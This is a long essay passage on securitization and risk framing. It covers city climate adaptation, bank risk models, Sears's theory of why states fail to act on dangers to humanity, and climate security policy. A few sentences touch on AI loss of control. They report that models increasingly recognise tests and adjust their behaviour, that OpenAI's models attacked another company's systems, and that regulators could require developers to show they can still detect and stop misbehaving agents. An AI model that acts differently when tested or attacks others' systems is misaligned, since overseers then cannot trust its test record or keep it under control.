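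Barquet and colleagues studied climate adaptation in Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. They read local plans, interviewed officials and experts, and checked their findings in a workshop. All four cities treated the climate as a risk, but this brought neither new political attention nor extraordinary measures. The researchers fear that the focus on protection and preparedness breeds complacency among residents, who come to see the problem as some agency's job. They suggest further research into whether talk of survival would bring more attention and money.

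The study cannot show that framing sea level rise as a threat would have created more urgency, because none of the four cities relied on that framing. Sea levels also rise over decades, which may explain the lack of urgency better than the cities' framing does.

Bergen's experience suggests that risk management can speed up after a shock. A landslide there in 2005 drew more attention to extreme weather and eventually led to a national effort to map land at risk of landslides and to stricter planning guidelines. The AI incidents of 2026 might have a similar effect on developers and regulators, but learning this way requires that the disaster be small enough to survive.

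For larger dangers, Stix and colleagues recommend wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Such plans could let governments act as quickly as they would against a threat, but within limits that legislators set before the emergency. The plans would still depend on a warning, and AISI cautions that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because people do not routinely track many of the relevant properties. The case for framing loss of control as a threat is therefore strongest where officials have good reason to expect it to be sudden and irreversible, with no reliable warning.

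Other critics worry that precaution will go too far. Barquet and colleagues warn that presenting danger as constant and part of everyday life may lead to exceptional measures across society and weaken democratic policymaking. Stix and colleagues propose a permanent effort against loss of control, in which society holds its state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension". Floyd requires emergency measures to end when the threat does, but this would be hard to apply because developers will keep making new systems.

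How much this matters depends on the measure. Permanent testing of models before release restricts developers but intrudes little on anyone else. Permanent monitoring of AI agents is more troubling, because monitoring what an agent does for someone may also expose that person's letters or accounts. Ordinary law can limit who sees such records and how long they keep them. The public can check those limits more easily if the monitoring has not become a secret security programme.

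### Who measures the risk?

Risk management can also take a problem away from voters and give it to specialists. Barquet and colleagues found that politicians in Halmstad were little involved in climate adaptation, while civil servants led the work with help from consultants. Most of the four cities they studied depended on private services for data that the cities could not collect or interpret themselves. The experts modelled hazards to buildings but paid much less attention to how poor health or segregation might make people more vulnerable.

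Choices about what to measure have political effects in AI regulation too. Fry argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) that the way policies like the EU's AI Act construct and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. A regulator could also overlook loss of control because it is harder to measure than, for example, errors in a hiring program.

AI developers know more about their models than most regulators do, so governments may come to depend on them as the cities depended on consultants. Voluntary safety frameworks suggest why this is a problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 7% for stating how much risk the company will accept (its risk tolerance). The company had described some unacceptable capabilities in words, such as helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The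 reviewers wanted a stated maximum, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm.

Banking supervisors have long let firms measure their own risks. van 't Klooster and Prodani (2025), in *Planetary financial policy and the riskification of nature*, trace this approach to the 1990s. (They use "riskification" more narrowly than Corry, to mean turning a danger into a measurable financial risk.) The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, came to rely on banks' own models. One influential method, "value at risk", estimates the largest loss to expect at a given level of confidence. A bank might calculate that it is 99% likely to lose no more than 8% of the value of its assets in the coming year.

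The estimates came from past prices, often over only one or three years, so a calm period made the future look safe. The rules that relied on them failed to prevent the 2007–2008 financial crisis and came to be seen as one of the conditions that made it possible. Van 't Klooster and Prodani report that the approach still survived the crisis largely intact.

Supervisors later extended it to environmental damage. If a farm depends on bees and the bees are dying out, for example, the farm's losses become a financial risk for its lenders. Banks have found the risks of a transition to a low-carbon economy much easier to estimate than those of biodiversity loss, because there is no standard unit for comparing, say, the decline of bees with the loss of a wetland. In 2020 the European Central Bank conceded that the EU's largest banks lacked the tools to assess how climate and environmental risks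 affected their balance sheets.

Like biodiversity, loss of control has no standard unit, and there is no long record of serious cases from which to calculate a probability. The few years of data that exist could mislead, as calm markets misled the banks. AISI found that leading models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so a clean test record may overstate how safely a model will act elsewhere.

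However, van 't Klooster and Prodani argue that risk management does not have to leave the measuring to firms. In a newer approach they describe, supervisors examine whether a bank could cope with specific environmental and policy scenarios, and can impose binding rules if it could not. The European Central Bank has already given banks deadlines for fixing weaknesses in how they manage these risks, with daily penalties for delay. An AI regulator could likewise ask developers to assume that chains of thought no longer reveal anything useful, and to show by a fixed date that they could still detect and stop a misbehaving agent. The regulator would not need to know how likely a loss of control is, but it would need the authority and the will to act when a developer could not show this. Van 't Klooster and Prodani found that bank supervisors' will to act varies between jurisdictions.

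## Why have states failed to act on dangers to humanity as a whole?

A regulator can order developers in its own country to prepare for a misbehaving AI system, but it has no authority over developers abroad. When a danger could reach everyone, several governments have to act, including some that distrust each other, and they have rarely done so. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that when the most powerful states fear each other more than the shared danger, they treat the danger as a matter of national security and compete. The history of atomic and biological weapons gives his explanation a good deal of support, but it also suggests that states give up a dangerous technology most easily when they have little use for it.

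### Security above the level of the state

Scholars speak of macrosecuritization when the referent object is larger than a state, an idea that Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed in a 2009 article. During the Cold War, for example, Western leaders spoke of defending the free world and Soviet leaders of defending socialism. Macrosecuritization can also restrain smaller rivalries. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies the theory to AI, notes that the Cold War often limited regional conflicts in this way. Greece and Turkey both stayed in NATO despite their dispute over Cyprus.

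Humanity securitization, which presents all of humanity as what must be protected, is harder to bring about than national securitization. A rival state's people are also in danger, so the speaker has to name a weapon, a technology or a process such as global warming as the threat, rather than the rival. It is also unclear who the audience is, because there is no world parliament that could grant emergency powers the way a national parliament can grant them to a president.

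In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments adopt a security policy whose aim is the survival of humanity. This policy would address human-made dangers that could end civilization or cause human extinction. He warned that ordinary national security policy could make these dangers worse.

### Sears's explanation

Sears then asked why governments had so seldom followed such a policy. In his doctoral dissertation, defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), he examined ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened all humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner* reports that four at least partly succeeded. They concerned the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke blocked the sunlight. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic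 energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity and AI.

Sears called states' failure to act on such dangers "macrosecuritization failure" and defined it narrowly. Someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue must have presented it as a threat to humanity's survival and said that extraordinary action offered hope of survival. States must then have done too little to make humanity safe. The definition excludes warnings from a prophet with no expertise or a scientist who said that nothing could help.

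In each case Sears found two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology or process threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves and work together. In the other, a rival threatens the nation, so the nation must become stronger, perhaps by using the same technology. The great powers decide which account prevails, because no world body has the authority or the means to protect humanity without them.

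Sears named three conditions that influence their choice. The first is the stability of the distribution of power between states. A state that is losing ground to a rival, or expects to, has more reason to fear that restraint will leave it vulnerable. The second is the strength and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the government, such as scientists, the armed forces and industry. The third is what political leaders believe about the danger and about their rivals. When these conditions favour national securitization, states fear their rivals more than the common threat.

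### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946

The American bomb project began in 1942 as an emergency measure on behalf of the nation and its allies. Scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the government ran the work in secret. American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

That same year, some of the people involved began to think about the danger to everyone. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how scientists and policymakers looked for a way to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while still sharing the benefits of atomic energy. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the three countries could agree on controls. Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret.

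After the bombing of Hiroshima, the scientists could argue in public. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, says they compared the world to two machine gunners in a small room, each defenceless and with a reason to fire first. For a short time, political leaders agreed with them. On 15 November 1945, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no defence against atomic weapons existed and that saving civilization required international control. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), they called for the United Nations to eliminate these weapons "from national armaments". The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to do this.

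To prepare a plan for the commission, the American government set up a committee in January 1946 under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote much of its report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the March 1946 report proposed a global authority that would manage every step of atomic production that could lead to a weapon and leave only peaceful uses to national governments.

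Under the design, only the authority could run uranium mines and enrichment plants. Any national plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was secretly serving a weapons programme, and other countries would have time to respond. But the authority would still have to be able to recognise a secret programme. *Atomic Energy Control*, a 1948 lecture printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, explained that the authority would therefore need to know more than anyone else about how to make weapons.

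Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added a rule that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system of control was working. Baruch introduced the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946, telling the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and then discuss controls.

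The United States and the Soviet Union each rejected the other's sequence for disarmament and inspection. The American plan required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme and open its territory to inspectors while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Shils recorded in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union rejected the commission majority's reports in December 1946 and September 1947, and that the majority then rejected a revised Soviet proposal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

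All three of Sears's conditions favoured national securitization. The war had just destroyed two great powers, and one of the two strongest that remained had a weapon the other lacked. The scientists had lost much of their influence and access when the wartime project ended, and they faced a security establishment that had controlled the issue from the start. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it.

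What leaders said is a poor guide to what happened. A 1972 study published by the U.S. Congress calls the Baruch Plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control, and Baruch spoke as if humanity's survival were at stake. But his terms protected the American nuclear monopoly until the last stage, so a Soviet official could reasonably have concluded that the United States was bargaining in its own interest while claiming to speak for humanity.

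### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most encouraging of the three cases Sears studied in depth. In 1968 the British government proposed that disarmament talks treat biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Many governments wanted to keep chemical weapons, and the British hoped a ban on biological weapons alone would be easier to agree on.

Richard Nixon, who became president the following January, ordered a review of the American programme. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that biological weapons were dangerous because they spread disease unpredictably, and unnecessary because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. They also argued that an American programme might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons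 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations.

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Soviet and American governments submitted identical drafts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned a whole class of weapons but had no system of inspection.

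Conditions for giving up biological weapons were much better in 1969, when Nixon renounced them, than they had been in 1946. Each superpower could now destroy the other with nuclear weapons, so giving up biological ones would not upset the balance between them. Few powerful people in Washington depended on the biological programme, and relations with Moscow were improving. Nixon's warning presented humanity as the referent object, but giving up the weapons also served the national interest. The decision is a good example of the argument in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) that security for humanity will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security.

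The Soviet government apparently did not think giving up biological weapons was in its interest. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to his colleague, the catastrophic risk researcher Haydn Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one with a destructive capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had publicly accepted the ban, but nobody could hold them to it without inspections.

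### AI since 2014

Sears's AI case begins in 2014. That year Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", a remark that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in a review of research on the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just brought the same worry to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence*. Both men described AI as a threat to humanity.

Governments soon came to treat AI as a matter of national security rather than a danger to humanity as a whole. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in the United States the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named China as the threat. Sears concluded that the national security framing had prevailed.

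He completed his dissertation about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he could not include the strongest attempts at humanity securitization. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked developers to pause the training of AI systems for six months, and scientists and company heads signed the extinction statement. Bareis and colleagues describe how quickly these warnings reached politicians. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech that September. A California bill co-drafted by the group behind the statement would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies liable. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

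Later American politics mostly fits the theory. China has been gaining on the United States, so the distribution of power is less stable than it was in 1972. In 2026, President Trump cited China when he dismissed warnings of an AI takeover. The domestic groups are harder to classify. The scientists who warned about the bomb in 1945 had no large business to protect, but the heads of AI companies have warned about their own products while selling them and asking for help against China.

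Bareis and colleagues would object to calling states' inaction a failure. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to humanity and found that many made bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when disaster might strike. They also found that the papers paid little attention to politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. If the danger is as speculative as they suggest, governments were sensible not to take extraordinary action.

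Their search dates from September 2024, however, and excluded work that wasn't peer-reviewed, which in this field includes most of the developers' own test reports. OpenAI's models have since attacked another company's systems. The attack makes loss of control much less speculative, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. It also doesn't settle whether Sears was right to class AI as a failure in 2022, when nobody could say what response would have been enough.

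### When restraint was cheap

The partial successes show that rivalry does not always win, but in most of them restraint cost the great powers little.

| Danger | What states did | Why it was easier than giving up the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty barred most countries from acquiring them | The five recognised nuclear powers kept their own |
| Biological weapons | The 1972 convention banned them | The United States thought it had no need of them |
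| Nuclear winter | The superpowers began to cut their arsenals in the late 1980s | They could cut deeply and still deter each other |
| Ozone hole | A 1987 treaty limited the chemicals responsible, and later versions phased them out | Industry could develop substitutes |

The response to ozone loss is the clearest case of states acting successfully on a danger to humanity as a whole. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light from the sun. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and within about two years governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these gases. No country could threaten another by making more refrigerator gas, so nobody had much reason to present the issue as a contest between nations.

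The case of nuclear winter is less certain. Scientists on both sides of the Cold War publicised it after 1983, and the number of nuclear warheads worldwide later fell from about 70,000 to roughly 12,000. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended, and its end would have reduced the arsenals anyway. A large nuclear war could still cause a nuclear winter, which Lewis-Jones treats as a central danger today.

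Belfield suggests adding the limits on missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1972. These are a better test of restraint because both countries wanted such defences. Each accepted that if one side could block a nuclear attack, the other would build more missiles to get through. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It suggests that rivals can give up something useful if both see that competing for it would leave them worse off.

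A weapon's usefulness does not fully explain what states do about it, because leaders' beliefs also matter. American officials decided that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, whereas Soviet officials with a similar nuclear arsenal secretly built more of them. This supports Sears's attention to leaders' beliefs, but the belief that mattered may have been about the weapons' value rather than their threat to humanity.

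### How a danger becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears's work and gives more weight to a technology's usefulness. It examines how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and why they then find it so hard to give up.

States failed to act when nuclear weapons were new partly because people disagreed about whether the weapons endangered the whole of humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but the leaders who could have agreed to it were unconvinced. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces, alliances and military plans had come to depend on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to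 control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and has become hard to control by the time they know.

States then kept the bomb because they thought it useful. Many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars because no government dares to start one. If they are right, the world has exchanged fairly frequent wars for a rare but much more destructive one. The chance that deterrence fails in any one year may be small, but it accumulates over time. If it were 1% a year, a leader who served for four years would face about a 4% chance of catastrophe, but the chance over a century would be about 63%. Each successive leader can therefore decide that the risk is worth taking.

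The article calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare disasters get less attention than they deserve, however terrible they would be. Surveys from the Cold War and more recent years support this. Many Americans and Russians think that a nuclear war could well kill them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as far in the future or beyond their control. Rendall concludes in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that if deterrence works as its defenders say, it benefits people alive now at the expense of those who will live after it fails.

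The article extends this reasoning to climate engineering and, more cautiously, to AI. AI may differ from nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous for as long as they exist. Many people think the danger from superintelligent AI will end once developers make such a system do what people intend. But alignment may turn out to be a long effort with no clear end, and a solution that works for one generation of systems may fail for the next. The risk could then be modest in each year and high over several decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI extinction, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is.

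In some respects, AI may become harder to give up than the bomb. States benefit from the bomb without using it, and only nine have one. Companies, hospitals and households use AI every day, and many of them would resist losing it. On the other hand, smaller AI failures have already happened and been widely publicized, while no nuclear war has occurred since 1945 to remind people of the danger. The comparison also fails if the yearly risk from AI is high. Leaders would then have a selfish reason to act, because the disaster could come while they are in office.

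### Does the theory explain failure or only describe it?

Sears's definition of failure creates a difficulty for his theory. In ordinary securitization theory, a move succeeds when the audience accepts it, even if the measures turn out badly. Sears also requires the response to be sufficient, and a move can meet the first condition without meeting the second. States accepted the case against biological weapons in 1972, for example, but the Soviet programme then made the danger worse. Judging sufficiency also requires an estimate of the danger itself, which the Copenhagen School mostly avoided.

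Sears's explanation also risks being circular. A historian who sees that two states failed to cooperate may infer that they must have put the nation first, and then use this to explain the failure. Sears's defenders can reply that defining a failure by its outcome is harmless as long as historians identify its causes separately. Doctors also define recovery by its outcome, and can still test which drugs cause it. Historians can fairly easily establish the balance of power and the influence of lobbies without knowing how negotiations ended. Leaders' beliefs are harder to establish independently, since politicians often conceal them and historians have to infer them partly from what the leaders did.

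The small number of cases is a more serious limit. There are only ten, and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. All three of Sears's conditions were bad in the early atomic case and fairly good in the biological case, so comparing the two cannot show which conditions mattered. Scholars also disagree about the outcomes. Sears counted two partial successes on nuclear weapons, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) write in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded yet. They find the existing explanations ad hoc and look for a better one in how people think about time, since saying that humanity's survival is threatened means saying that its time may run out.

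Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, offers an explanation that does not depend on how anyone frames the danger. When a technology is new, states are uncertain what it will do, and some are far better able to develop it than others. This makes it hard for them to agree on strict rules, even when all would gain from them. Agreement becomes easier with time, but meanwhile societies build so much around the technology that governments have less reason and less ability to change the rules.

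Most of the evidence fits Rabitz's explanation about as well as it fits Sears's. The atomic talks took place when the bomb was new and only one country had it. Biological weapons and the gases that damage ozone had existed for decades before states restricted them. If framing is decisive, scientists and officials could make an AI agreement more likely by persuading leaders that AI itself is the threat. If Rabitz is right, persuasion will achieve less until governments know more about the technology and the gap between them narrows, though waiting also has drawbacks.

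The explanations can also be combined. Unequal capabilities are part of what Sears meant by the distribution of power, and uncertainty leaves leaders free to believe what suits them. At most, the cases support the claim that a warning about humanity's survival is seldom enough to make rival great powers restrain themselves, and that they are more likely to do so when restraint also serves their national interest. This role for national interest makes it hard to treat the two kinds of securitization as strict opposites. A misaligned AI system that nobody could stop would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, so a government could in principle fear it for purely national reasons.

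### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted humanity securitization to succeed more often, but Hobson and Corry doubt that this would be safe. In *Existential security* (2023), they point out that calling for humanity's protection is itself a securitizing move, and that someone has to decide who belongs to humanity, what threatens it and what others must do. Since humanity has no government of its own, the most powerful states and their experts would probably decide. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would extend existing inequalities and present its own interests as everyone's.

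They give historical reasons for this fear. Colonisers often excluded the people they conquered from "humanity" or "civilization" and used violence in the name of both. Talk of a single humanity also hides large differences in how much people do to create extreme risks and how exposed they are to them. The article *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* similarly asks whose survival people have in mind when they discuss nuclear weapons.

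Hobson and Corry also doubt that the idea of security can be extended from the nation to the planet without bringing along the secrecy and exceptional powers that states have used to protect themselves against enemies. Applying it to risks as well as direct threats could make its scope almost limitless, because the conditions that might lead to disaster are everywhere. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention may make it easy for a few people to destroy civilization. Bostrom discusses preventing this through constant worldwide surveillance, with police ready to step in before anyone acts.

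The Baruch Plan shows that the concern is realistic. It would have created an international authority to control uranium production everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States and its friends held most of the votes at the United Nations at the time, so Soviet diplomats thought the authority would in effect be an instrument of American power. But if they had accepted the plan, the world might have avoided an arms race that produced tens of thousands of warheads.

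Sears had raised a similar doubt himself. In reflections from 2020 that Belfield quotes, he admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity and for what purpose. He thought setting priorities for the whole world required a truly global discussion.

His defenders can also answer that national securitization concentrates power too. The wartime bomb project was secret from the public and nearly all of Congress, and the rest of the world had no say in it. The fair comparison is therefore between two kinds of emergency power, only one of which aims to protect people outside the country. Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization offers a partial safeguard. *When Is Securitization Morally Required* explains that securitization becomes a duty only after states have tried plausible, less harmful alternatives and these have failed. States would therefore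 have no duty to create a world authority over AI as a first resort, although the theory could still permit one if it promised to work better than the alternatives. That permission would matter if loss of control came too quickly for states to try anything else, but it also weakens the safeguard.

How far Hobson and Corry's fear applies to an agreement depends largely on what the agreement requires. The ozone treaty set limits for every country without creating a global police force. It gave poorer countries more time to comply and later helped them pay for substitutes. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is closer to what Hobson and Corry fear, since it let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. An AI agreement that held all developers to the same limits would resemble the ozone treaty. If two governments kept building the most powerful systems while inspecting everyone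 else's computers, other countries would have good reason to question whether the agreement was protecting their survival too.

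## What did security framing do to climate policy?

Diplomats, military officers and intelligence agencies had called global warming a security threat for years, but Nathan Sears still counted it among the dangers to humanity on which states had failed to act. The security framing brought the issue attention and some money. It did much less to cut emissions, because the agencies that took up the issue worked mostly on the effects of warming. In the United States, a new administration cancelled much of that work in 2025.

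### From climate refugees to a "threat multiplier"

Environmental campaigners were among the first to describe climate change as a danger to security. *From ‘securitization’ of climate change to ‘climatization’ of the security field* (Oels, 2012) traces the idea to groups such as the Worldwatch Institute, which warned from 1988 of millions of climate refugees. The American and Australian governments, among others, were reluctant to accept that there was a problem, and images of countries disappearing under the sea made inaction harder to defend. Security language faded from international politics after governments agreed on the United Nations climate convention in 1992. It returned in 2003, when the Pentagon commissioned a worst-case scenario in which temperatures in North America and Europe suddenly fell by 5°F, leading to scarcity, mass migration and war.

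The most influential American version of this framing came from CNA, a research organisation with roots in the US Navy. According to the Wilson Center, CNA brought together 11 retired generals and admirals in September 2006. After eight months they concluded that climate change was a serious threat to national security and a "threat multiplier" for instability in some of the world's most volatile regions. The phrase means that warming worsens problems such as poverty, weak government and disputes over water, rather than starting wars by itself. The officers wanted the government to make cutting emissions a priority and to restructure part of the armed forces so that troops could step in where climate disasters overwhelmed a state.

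In April 2007 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate change. More than 50 delegations spoke, as the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007) records. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, said the issue was "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world" rather than narrow national security. China's delegate replied that the Council had no professional competence in climate change. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, accused the Council of taking over the work of more representative bodies. The Pacific island states disagreed, because warming was as great a threat to them as guns and bombs were to large nations.

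Most of the objectors accepted that climate change was dangerous. Oels reports that 80% of the speakers expected it to have serious effects on the security of people in developing countries. The objectors opposed moving the issue to the Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. The Council issued a statement of concern in 2011, but Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* counts only two open debates on climate change in the Council's first decade of dealing with it.

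The European Union still adopted the phrase "threat multiplier" in 2008, and the UN Secretary-General adopted it in 2009. By 2014, CNA's retired officers thought it too weak and used "catalyst for conflict" instead (Mogelgaard, 2014, *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*). In 2021, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called climate change "an existential threat to our nation's security".

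### Why scholars called it a failure

Oels used the Copenhagen School's test and looked for measures outside normal politics. Julia Trombetta had imagined such measures as Security Council resolutions imposing emission targets, military action against polluting factories, or surveillance of each person's emissions. Nothing of the kind happened. After the September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis, heads of government held emergency talks and rushed laws through with little consultation, but they left climate change to existing forums, mainly the negotiations under the climate convention. Few of the people who called climate change a security issue had asked for more than that.

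Between 2007 and 2009 climate change was at the top of the agenda in the European Union, the G8 and the United Nations, and Oels thinks that talk of security helped put it there. But in late 2007 negotiators in Bali postponed the main decisions to a summit in Copenhagen two years later, and in the meantime the financial crisis became the priority. President Barack Obama could not get a climate law through Congress before the summit, which ended without formally adopting the Copenhagen Accord. A year later, in Cancún, governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C but let each rich country choose its own emission cuts.

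Rich countries also promised poorer ones $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020, to cut emissions and adapt to warming. The $100 billion was roughly equal to all the world's development aid in 2006. By mid-2009, however, rich countries had pledged only about $350 million for adaptation projects. Oels concludes that the securitization failed by the Copenhagen School's standard. The failure is reassuring to that school's scholars, who fear undemocratic emergency measures even in a good cause.

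*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (Methmann and Rothe, 2012) found that people in global climate politics often spoke of an apocalypse and then proposed piecemeal, technical solutions of the kind associated with risk management. Methmann and Rothe argue that the frightening language and the modest proposals are connected. Drawing on their work, Cassegard (2015) explains that apocalyptic language makes all of humanity the victim and names no enemy. It also presents the problem as too large for politicians to handle, which rules out exceptional measures. Officials can still manage the risk, and the fear of catastrophe gives them authority to do so. Methmann and Rothe compare them to the Christian clergy, who relied on images of the end of the world to guide believers.

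Climate policy did remain modest after climate change was framed as a security threat, but the framing may not have been the cause. Governments had a simpler reason to take only modest measures, since their economies ran on coal, oil and gas. Still, anyone who expects a more terrifying warning to bring a stronger response has to explain why that did not happen with climate change.

### Four countries compared

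The judgment that security framing failed comes mostly from studies of the United Nations. In *Klimakämpfe* (2016), von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann objected that global climate politics can be understood only against the background of national debates, and compared four of them. They distinguished framings by what was endangered (a state's territory, individual people or the planet) and by whether speakers described a threat or a risk in Corry's sense. The table is based on the project's results in *Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*, which the DFG, Germany's national research foundation, published.

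| Country | Main security framing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Threat to territory | Adaptation, mainly in the defence sector |
| Germany | Threat to individual people | Emission cuts, and a focus on foreign and development policy |
| Mexico | Risk to individual people, in milder language | Ambitious climate policy, helped by a parallel environmental debate |
| Turkey | None that succeeded; economic growth and energy supply came first | Little ambitious climate policy |

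Wealth cannot explain these differences. Von Lucke and colleagues point out that Mexico and Turkey had almost the same income per person in 2010. Germany and the United States were both rich. Yet Germany and Mexico ranked in the top ten of an international index of climate performance from 2008 to 2013, while the United States and Turkey shared 52nd place.

The comparison suggests that the choice of referent object, meaning what is said to be threatened, affects policy. Americans spoke of danger to the state, and their armed forces prepared for a warmer world. The German government did more about the causes of climate change, in a debate that focused on danger to human beings. Turkey is a difficult case for Wæver's preference for normal politics, because climate change was not treated as a security issue there and still received little attention.

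But the comparison cannot separate the effects of the framings from those of the politics that produced them. Germany had a strong Green party and might have cut emissions whatever its officials said about security. American campaigners turned to national security partly because they thought no other argument would persuade politicians. Von Lucke and colleagues accept that a framing's success depends on who promotes it and what debate it enters. They also found that governments that framed the danger differently disagreed about what protecting the climate meant, which made an effective treaty harder to reach.

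### From emissions to bases and borders

Campaigners for emission cuts warned of consequences that governments already feared, such as refugees and war. But a government that fears refugees can strengthen its borders much sooner than it can cut its emissions. Research that Oels cites found that warnings about climate refugees turned policy away from emissions and towards migration and border control. Migration experts also doubted these warnings, because the poorest people can rarely afford to go further than a neighbouring country.

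The phrase "threat multiplier" made a similar shift easy, because if warming mainly worsens existing problems, officials can work on those problems and leave the warming to someone else. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues analysed 70 British government and parliamentary documents in *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*. They argue that calling climate change a "risk multiplier", as Britain's 2010 security strategy did, implied that existing methods would be enough if officials applied them harder, which made difficult and expensive changes seem unnecessary.

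Security framing also brought climate change to defence ministries, which can raise a sea wall around a naval base or fly food to a flooded city but can't tax petrol or close a coal plant. Oels summarises Michael Brzoska's review of 24 national security strategies, which found that two-thirds recognised climate change as a threat. The main recommendation in these strategies, and in defence planning documents, was greater capacity to manage disasters. In Scientific American's *Pentagon Starts Purging Climate Change Measures*, the former Pentagon official John Conger sums up the military's interest as "missions and not emissions".

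Security staff also applied familiar methods to climate change. The Pentagon's 2003 scenario proposed using aid agencies' rankings of the neediest places to identify "migration hot spots" and "conflict hot spots". This could make people whom officials had seen as vulnerable look dangerous. In Europe, security officials who had long wanted more satellites and transport capacity began citing climate change as a reason to provide them.

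Security agencies added climate change to their work without changing the purpose of that work, which Oels calls the "climatization" of security. In *Rendering climate change governable by risk*, Oels (2013) argues that since 2007 governments have aimed to prepare for effects of unchecked warming that they treat as inevitable. Officials who treat those effects as inevitable have little reason to ask about emissions.

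Some of this would have happened without any talk of security. In 2001 the UN's climate science panel reported that warming had already begun and nobody could stop it entirely, so countries needed to adapt. Floods and storms also pushed British policy toward adaptation. Security was a small part of climate policy, which still consisted mostly of emission cuts and ordinary adaptation. The agencies therefore probably added work on consequences rather than taking people off work on causes. The greater danger was that a government could point to this work as proof that it was dealing with climate change.

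### New audiences

Defenders of the framing reply that it reached people whom environmental arguments did not. A retired admiral who calls for lower emissions is harder to dismiss than a green activist. In President Trump's first term, his director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, included climate change in the annual threat assessment even though the president did not share the concern. Similarly, when Chmutina and colleagues asked 23 security experts and senior policymakers in Britain in 2015 what had influenced security, the participants raised climate change themselves.

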